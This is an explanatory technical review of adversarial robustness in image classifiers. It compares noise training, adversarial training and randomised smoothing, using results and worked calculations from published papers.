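A network can resist small attacks without becoming more robust to noise. Ford and colleagues found this in the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. It did better than the ordinary network only on randomly warped digits, with 93.2% accuracy compared with 89.5%.

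The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, which works because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Suppose it treats every value below 0.5 as 0 and every value above 0.5 as 1. An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.3 cannot move a black or white pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves about 5% of them across, or about 37 of the 784 pixels. The linear formula doesn't apply here because a threshold's output changes in a jump. This defence is much less useful for colour photographs, which have many intermediate values.

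### Predictive but fragile features

The half-space model gives the distance to an error but does not explain why training produces a boundary so close to the images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change to the image.

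They tested this by building a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on such images only, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the new labels were random. If the crafted changes were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10%. In a stricter version, all images of one class received the same new label, so a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

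Training with noise does little to stop a network from relying on faint patterns spread across an image. Suppose that a pattern raises or lowers every value in a CIFAR image by 0.01 in one class and does the opposite in another. Across all 3,072 values, this places an image 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55 from the boundary between the classes. Under noise with σ = 0.1, a classifier using only this pattern would choose the wrong class about twice in 100 million cases. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each value by slightly more than 0.01, or about three grey levels. Noise would need a σ of around 0.5 to make the pattern unreliable, which would also hide much of the image's visible content.

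The fragile-features account complements the half-space formula, but Ilyas and colleagues reject the idea that high dimension alone causes adversarial misclassification. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial accuracy under attack, even though the images had as many pixels as before.

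Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights instead of a predictive pattern. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even for networks with random weights, which have learned no patterns from data.

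### Two recent explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Each active feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that their effects on one target add up. The linear score shows the same contrast between effects that cancel and effects that add up.

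In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made them easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, superposition could be measured only indirectly and could not be varied, so the evidence that it causes errors in real networks is weaker.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that networks assign far too many kinds of image to each class. They adjusted random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network assigned them to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but the classes of the most robust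 network still had about 250 dimensions.

The correlation is informative, but the method may create part of it. Random noise images already vary in every dimension, and they will still vary that way after adjustment if a short adjustment is enough to reach the class. If a network requires longer adjustments, the adjusted images will tend to vary less. A high dimension also doesn't distinguish this explanation from the half-space model, because a half-space extends in all n dimensions.

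## Noise-trained networks under attack, compared with adversarial training

A network trained with random noise resists very small crafted changes somewhat better than an ordinary network, but there is little evidence that it resists changes of the size researchers usually test. Adversarial training, which uses crafted changes instead of random ones, protects much better, but it takes several times as much computation, usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and has its own overfitting problem. These results are for networks that train with noise but classify without it.

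### Two experiments from 2014

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, compared random and crafted changes of the same size. They trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST digits. They attacked the networks using the fast gradient sign method with an L-infinity limit of 0.25, which let it change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. They trained one network on images with each pixel value randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, and another on images with a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each pixel.

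| Training | Error rate on crafted digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random amount up to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The random noise and the attack both move each of an image's 784 values up or down by 0.25. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ ways to do this, and a random one rarely resembles the attack's. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the noise often makes an image easier to classify.

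The 17.9% comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. A multi-step attack would probably have caused more errors.

Adversarial training also reduced overfitting in this experiment. It lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and in a larger network from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. On photographs, adversarial training has mostly reduced clean accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that training on several types of random noise instead of adversarial images did not help against adversarial examples.

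Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured robustness differently. They set no limit on the attack, tuning it until it fooled the network on at least 99% of images, and recorded the average size of the changes. Every network's error rate on crafted inputs was therefore close to 100% by design, so only the size of the changes is informative about robustness.

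| Training of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units | Error on clean digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise on the input, σ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the input and hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Penalty on the slope of each layer | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Slope penalty and input noise | 2.2% | 0.108 |

Attacks had to change images 9% more to fool networks trained with input noise, and 17% more to fool those trained with the slope penalty. The changes were probably measured as root-mean-square per pixel, although the formula in Gu and Rigazio's paper lacks the square root. If so, input noise raised the L2 distance from about 2.4 to 2.7. The true distances to the nearest errors are likely smaller, because Gu and Rigazio used one attack setting for all images instead of searching for the smallest change to each. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks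 on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

A gain of this size is consistent with the other experiment, which found no clear benefit. If training with noise increases the distance to the nearest misclassified input by a tenth, an attack that can change the input by much more than that distance will still succeed.

### A search inside every training step

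Noise training minimises the average loss over random changes δ. Adversarial training replaces this average with a maximum and looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), with δ no larger than ε.

A training step has two parts:

1. In the inner search, the program holds the weights fixed and runs an attack, usually PGD, on every image in the batch. The attack looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most.
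2. In the outer update, the program holds the altered images fixed, keeps their original labels and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

The search starts afresh for every batch, because each update to the weights also changes which alterations do most harm.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner search has an exact answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score w · x + b. The worst change within an L-infinity limit of ε lowers the margin y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training then minimises the average of

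log( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b) ) )

Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones leave the average margin as it was. The formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has the wrong sign on the penalty for one of the two classes.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles a standard weight penalty, but it is inside the loss, so it has almost no effect once the margin is much larger than ε‖w‖₁ and the loss is close to zero. A standard weight penalty still pushes the weights toward zero, however well the classifier does.

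The inner search accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses ten search steps, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Even so, training a network with 36 million weights for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 took only 2.5 hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. The four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used three search steps in training, which takes about four times the ordinary computation. Noise training only has to draw random numbers, which adds almost no computation.

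### Attacks of a quarter of a grey level

Rusak and colleagues compared noise training with adversarial training on ImageNet. They attacked four versions of ResNet-50 with up to 200 gradient steps per image, using PGD for the L-infinity limit and DDN, a similar method, for the L2 limit.

| Training | Clean images | Under L2 attack, size 0.12 | Under L-infinity attack, size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
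| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The change of 0.001 in these attacks is about a quarter of one grey level out of 255, but it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 57 percentage points. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the altered picture would erase the change. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers to the network.

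The L2 limit is stricter still. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, a change of length 0.12 moves each by less than a tenth of a grey level. An L-infinity limit of 0.001 allows an L2 length of up to 0.39, about three times as much, so the three networks without adversarial training did worse in the last column, as expected.

Noise training helped a little at these sizes without lowering clean accuracy. Of the images that each network classified correctly when clean, 24% were still classified correctly under the L-infinity attack with ordinary training, 37% with Gaussian noise and 97% with adversarial training. Using the learned noise instead of Gaussian noise raised the share by only half a percentage point under this attack.

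The experiment does not show that noise training gives useful protection. The noise-trained network had already lost 47 points of accuracy at 0.001, and the usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet, 4/255, is about 16 times as large. The network would probably have little accuracy left at that limit. Sehwag and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on 24 random transformations including noise, had 0% accuracy at 2/255.

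The attack was also too small to show the full gap between the methods, since it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by just two points. Rusak and colleagues used it to check that noise training had not accidentally made the network more vulnerable, rather than to compare the methods fully.

Noise training did better on MNIST. It raised accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6% under an L-infinity attack of size 0.1, and from 73.2% to 89.2% under an L2 attack of size 1.5. The 2014 control experiment, with the same digits, had found almost no benefit. One likely reason is that the newer experiment used more noise relative to the attack. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, five times the L-infinity limit, whereas the 2014 training noise moved no pixel further than the attack could. The half-space model also suggests that noise training helps most when the noise is strong and the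 attack is small. However, the two experiments used different kinds of network, which may explain some of the difference.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Other random alterations give a similar picture. Training with simulated lens blur, for example, had no clear effect under attack. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, re-tested five newer kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10, and four of them on CIFAR-100:

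- MixUp blends two training images and their labels.
- Manifold MixUp does the same with the values inside the network.
- CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another.
- Cutout blanks out a square.
- Generated images, from a diffusion model, replace some of the photographs.

Most earlier studies reported that these methods improve robustness, but they always combined them with classical augmentation, such as crops, flips and rotations. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested each method with and without classical augmentation. They altered between 10% and 100% of the training images and averaged three runs per setting.

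When used without classical augmentation (crops, flips and rotations), MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made networks clearly more vulnerable than no augmentation did, and Cutout made them slightly more vulnerable. Generated images made little difference. Classical augmentation alone gave a large improvement, and adding a newer method to it generally did not increase robustness further. The earlier gains therefore seem to have come mainly from classical augmentation.

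CutMix and Manifold MixUp also raised accuracy on clean images but lowered it under attack, so a method that reduces overfitting can make a network easier to fool.

The main results come from attacks with an L-infinity limit of 1/255 or an L2 limit of 0.1, which the researchers chose as just large enough to reveal differences. At 1/255, the networks' error rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 60% to 95%. At the standard limit of 8/255, error was above 99% for every kind of augmentation. Classical augmentation is therefore a large improvement under the smaller attack, but its benefit under the standard attack is too small to matter.

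Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also counted how often a random change of size 0.1 altered a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 this happened in about 0.3% to 1% of cases, while the L2 attack of the same size caused errors on roughly 50% to 90% of images. Networks with more random errors were generally also easier to attack. Random changes can therefore help rank similar networks, but they miss nearly all the errors an attacker would find.

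An attack can also be weak because it does not account for the defence. Gu and Rigazio trained a separate network to remove Gaussian noise from digits and placed it in front of the classifier. This cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 4.9%, but they had crafted those digits against the classifier alone. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, the attack needed smaller changes than it had against the classifier alone. With a similar denoiser trained on adversarial digits, the average change needed fell from 0.087 to 0.051.

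Many later defences failed for related reasons. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) list several that stronger attacks defeated in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, including detectors of adversarial examples and methods that only made gradients useless to the attacker. A noise-trained network has no hidden component of this kind, so an attacker can follow its gradients directly. The main danger in evaluating noise training is therefore testing with too small a perturbation limit or too few attack steps.

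### Overfitting in adversarial training

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the peak came shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100.

The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best point in training and averaged over the last five epochs. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

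| Data and attack limit | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ImageNet figures at the end of training varied a good deal from epoch to epoch, but the gap between them and the best figures is far too large to be chance. The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in training.

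Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the problem because, as Rebuffi and colleagues note, it continues to improve on both training and test images while robust test accuracy falls. The remedy is to set some images aside, attack them at intervals during training and keep the version of the network that classifies them most accurately under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method, early stopping on adversarial examples, in 2014.

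Early stopping was as useful as several years of new training methods. One of these, TRADES, adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes under attack. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 seemed a substantial advance, but plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

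They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on the weights, Cutout, MixUp and adding unlabelled images. Some of these methods reduced the late decline, but only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and its results fluctuated widely.

The choice of loss may contribute to robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a version of adversarial training in which the inner search looks for a perturbation that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one, while the outer update lowers the usual smooth loss. This version removed robust overfitting in an experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

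### When added distortions help

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation does help adversarial training if the program also averages the network's weights over time. After every training step, it updates a second set of weights θ′:

θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

Training does not use the averaged weights θ′, but the finished network classifies with them. With batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images, they mostly reflect the weights from about the last ten epochs.

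Averaging works best when the averaged versions of the network are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes each later version worse than the one before, so they are no longer equally accurate. In ordinary adversarial training with random crops, the averaged network therefore also gets worse after the learning rate drops, but more slowly.

Without averaging, accuracy stayed level late in training with CutMix or MixUp but declined with Cutout. CutMix reached about the same peak as random crops alone, and MixUp reached a lower one, which agrees with the earlier finding that augmentation does not beat early stopping. With averaging, the networks trained with CutMix or MixUp kept improving until the end of training, while Cutout gained less.

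In a WideResNet with 36 million weights, CutMix with weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over random crops with weight averaging. MixUp raised it by only 0.91 points, which the researchers attributed to underfitting. The best CutMix network reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks limited to 8/255, compared with 57.20% for the network it built on. The researchers trained two networks per setting and kept the better one, but found similar improvements with other networks, datasets and attack limits.

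CutMix lowered robustness in one study and raised it in another. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trained without attacks, so CutMix was supposed to provide the robustness itself. Rebuffi and colleagues used adversarial training, whose inner search for attacks provided the robustness, and CutMix only kept the network from fitting the attacked training images too closely. Random distortions seem to be much more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

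### More images, real or generated

Extra images reduce robust overfitting more than altered copies of the training images do. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from a larger collection, with labels assigned by a trained network, robust overfitting disappeared. Weight averaging still improved the result.

A generator can supply the images if no suitable photographs are available. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the table from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In that table, a small network, PreActResNet-18, has 58.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with 100 million generated images, 2,000 times the size of the original training set. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.75% for RPAT, a 2025 method, with the same type of network and the same attack limit.

 

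That is a gap of almost eight points, compared with about three from CutMix. The comparison is rough because the training recipes also differ in other ways.

The advantage of generated images over CutMix is plausible because a generator produces new images, while CutMix only recombines the 50,000 original photographs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that larger training sets lowered both clean and robust error in adversarially trained transformers. Without adversarial training, however, generated images had little effect on robustness in Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' tests.

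### The best robust accuracies

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. These were the most robust ones:

| Data and attack limit | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

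All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small deviations in a trained network's internal values. The newest model on the leaderboard is also from 2024, so the leaderboard may lack stronger networks published since.

Adversarial training has improved considerably. The record-holding ImageNet network is more accurate under an attack of 4/255 than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' comparison was under an attack one sixteenth as large. But an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of the test images.

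Progress has been much slower for small networks. For PreActResNet-18, *Robust Alignment* lists 50.09% on CIFAR-10 for a 2020 method and 50.75% for RPAT, five years later. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 25.16% and 27.63%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives similar figures for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, whose lowest accuracy across several attacks with another 2025 method was 49.10% on CIFAR-10 and 26.22% on CIFAR-100. Much of the improvement in the records therefore probably comes from larger networks and more training images.

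The records also apply only to the stated type of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Accuracy in the worst case over these attacks was below random guessing.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, although less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models that Bunzel reviewed rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Robust models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit, 7.6 points with the L-infinity limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. Noise training did not lower the clean accuracy of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, so it remains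 the better choice for preserving clean accuracy where the main concern is grainy images and not an attacker.

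## Adding noise at prediction time as well

A network can also receive noise when it classifies an image. Some defences use this randomness to try to confuse attackers, but several prominent ones failed once attacks averaged over it. Randomised smoothing instead takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. This gives a proven distance within which no change to the image can alter the result, but the distance is short and certifying it takes thousands of runs of the network.

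### Why randomness alone rarely stops an attack

A gradient attack on a randomised defence can fail if it uses only one random draw at each step. The gradient is correct for that draw, but the network will use a different one when it classifies the finished image. The attacker needs a single change to the image that raises the loss on average over all draws. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can compute the gradient for several draws at each step and follow the mean. This is called expectation over transformation.

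A few draws are often enough to estimate the part of the gradient that all draws share. Suppose the random part of each gradient is three times as long as the shared part. The cosine of the angle between one gradient and the shared part is then about 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. Averaging 20 draws divides the squared length of the random part by 20, from 9 to 0.45, which raises the cosine to about 1/√1.45 = 0.83.

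Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on making gradients misleading or unusable, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the broken defences were random at prediction time:

- One resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.
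- The other randomly switched off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack with many steps and ten draws per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L-infinity limit of about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. They also list five warning signs of unusable gradients. For example, one-step attacks may outperform multi-step ones, or attacks without access to gradients may outperform those with full access. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to unusable gradients.

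### Noise in a hidden layer

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add noise to the values inside a network, usually after its second convolutional layer. They record how an attack or a corruption changes these values, then draw Gaussian noise that varies most in the same directions as those changes. They freeze the layers before the noise and retrain the later ones with it. They apparently keep the noise on during testing.

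Their main tests used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracy under four attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.16. Plain noise has the same strength in every direction.

| Attack | No noise | Plain noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |
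| Square Attack (no gradients) | 6% | 59% | 75% |

The paper does not make clear whether the attacks were averaged over the noise, or whether they targeted the noisy network or the original one, so the accuracies may be too high. The results show neither of the two warning signs described above, since multi-step attacks were more effective than the one-step attack and Square Attack was the least effective, but this is only weak evidence that the accuracies are reliable.

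Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve its score. Noise in the scores can make a useless change look like an improvement. This probably explains part of the jump in accuracy from 6% to 59% with plain noise, because the same noise raised accuracy under AutoPGD by only four points.

The results on ordinary corruptions are easier to interpret because no attacker is using gradients. Shaped noise raised accuracy on motion-blurred images from 30% to 64%, but it did not help with elastic warps, and noise shaped for one corruption usually did little for others. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and report that adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.1, compared with 57% for their method.

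### Input noise with a retrained response

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, add Gaussian noise to the input image, with σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They freeze an adversarially trained network, insert small trainable functions before its activation units and train these functions on attacked, noisy images. At prediction time, the system adds fresh noise, applies a smoothing filter 50 times and classifies the result once, without a vote.

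Unlike the hidden-layer experiment, this one did account for the noise. The attacker knows everything except the noise that the system will draw, and the main attacks averaged gradients over 20 draws per step (10 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes). At the usual limit of 8/255, the accuracies under a version of AutoAttack for random defences were:

| Data | Starting method, no noise | DIGN | DIGN on clean images |
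|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.4% | 35.5% | 42.3% |

Several of the paper's results suggest that the CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the true robust accuracy. If the figure were accurate, this small network would be slightly more robust than the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard.

One concern is the number of noise draws over which an attack averages the gradient. Before adding the filter, Ye and colleagues compared the gradients for different noise draws on the same image. The mean cosine between two gradients was 0.43 when they only added noise to the original network, but about 0.001 after they trained the inserted functions, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. If the gradients have similar lengths, a mean cosine of 0.001 means that the squared length of the random part is about 1,000 times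 that of the part shared across draws. An average of 20 draws would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the shared direction, and reaching 0.83 would take more than 2,000 draws. An attack with many steps partly makes up for this, because each step uses new draws.

Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, and it had not levelled off. With the filter, it fell by less than one point between 5 and 30 draws. But the filter is applied 50 times in a row, and according to Athalye and colleagues, this kind of repeated computation can make gradients unusable.

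Attacks that avoided the exact gradients lowered accuracy more than PGD, which used them. Accuracy was 79.6% under PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws, but 75.7% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 75.8% when the attacker switched off the noise and ignored the filter while computing gradients. The L2 attack with a limit of 0.5 lowered accuracy only from 82.3% on clean images to 82.2%, whereas it reduced the starting method's accuracy to 58.2%. These results suggest that the gradients were unreliable for constructing attacks.

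The trained functions also made the network easier to attack when no noise was added. With neither noise nor filter, its accuracy under attack was 37.4%, almost ten points below that of the starting method. So the defence depends on randomness at prediction time, and 76.1% is best treated as an upper limit on its robust accuracy. An attack with hundreds or thousands of random draws per step would be a better test.

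### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing does not depend on confusing anyone. The attacker may know the network, the noise distribution and the voting procedure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee that is possible from the vote alone, improving on two earlier proofs. Their procedure certifies an image x as follows:

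1. Run the base network on 100 copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the candidate class. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is ½ or less, give no answer. Otherwise, return the class and a radius R.

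The fresh copies in step 2 prevent a bias, because a class that happened to win the first count would otherwise also get an inflated estimate. With p_B as an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class, the radius is

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. No change to the image with an L2 length below R can alter the outcome of the ideal vote, which is the class with the highest probability over all possible noise.

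If σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as "panda", the lower bound p_A is 0.99, so every other class has a probability of at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. With 991 copies out of 1,000, the share would be the same but less certain, so the lower bound would drop to about 0.977 and the radius to about 1.0.

In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This can understate the radius if several classes share the remaining votes, but they found that one runner-up usually gets most of them.

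### Why the guarantee holds

An attacker's change δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The two clouds overlap, so a class that wins by a large margin in one cannot lose all its votes in the other. The proof gives the maximum number of votes it could lose.

Among all classifiers that give "panda" a probability of p_A around x, the one that gives it the lowest probability around x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This is the half-space from the earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error. For this worst classifier, the probability around x + δ is

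Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, "panda" keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1.0. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16, so the prediction is guaranteed only for changes shorter than that.

The proof assumes nothing about how the base network works, so it covers networks of any size or design. The guarantee is also the strongest possible given only the class probabilities, because for any larger change to the input, there is some classifier with the same probabilities for which the predicted class would no longer win the vote. A particular network may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

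For a single network, the half-space formula only estimates the distance to the nearest error, and real networks can have much closer errors. For the vote, the same formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance. A small region of errors next to x can make a single network fail, but it contains few of the noisy copies and so hardly affects the vote. The guarantee therefore applies only if the system votes every time it classifies an image, and not if it runs the noise-trained network once, with or without noise.

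Voting does not always make a classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with two classes, the vote always agrees with the classifier itself and the ideal radius is the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing therefore leaves this classifier's robustness unchanged and only provides a slower way to measure that distance.

A certificate also does not show that the class is correct. If the system certifies a radius for an altered photograph that is larger than the alteration, the original would get the same class, but both answers could be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

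### Why the base network needs noise training

The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy copies consistently. At σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a 224 by 224 photograph lie about 194 from the original in L2 distance before any clipping. A network trained only on clean photographs has had no training on images this noisy, so its votes are split among classes or favour a wrong one.

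Training with noise helps the correct class win the vote at prediction time. The noisy cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the noise, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the average of p. That average is a smooth stand-in for the share of votes the correct class receives.

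Cohen and colleagues trained each base network with the same noise level σ that they used for voting. When they kept σ = 0.5 for the vote but trained with other noise levels, certified accuracy fell, and it appeared to fall more with too little training noise than with too much.

### More noise certifies larger changes but costs accuracy

The noise level that permits a large radius also hides detail. These are Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet test images:

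| Noise (σ) | Vote on clean images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. An L2 change of length 1.0 is enough to move one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by about 8 grey levels each. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 61% at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0, using the best σ for each radius.

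The zeros in the table come from the number of copies, not from the network. Even if every copy votes for the same class, a finite count cannot establish that p_A equals 1. At 99.9% confidence, n unanimous votes show only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Radius | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | About 300 |
| 3σ | About 5,100 |
| 4σ | About 220,000 |
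| 5σ | About 24 million |

With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card released in 2018.

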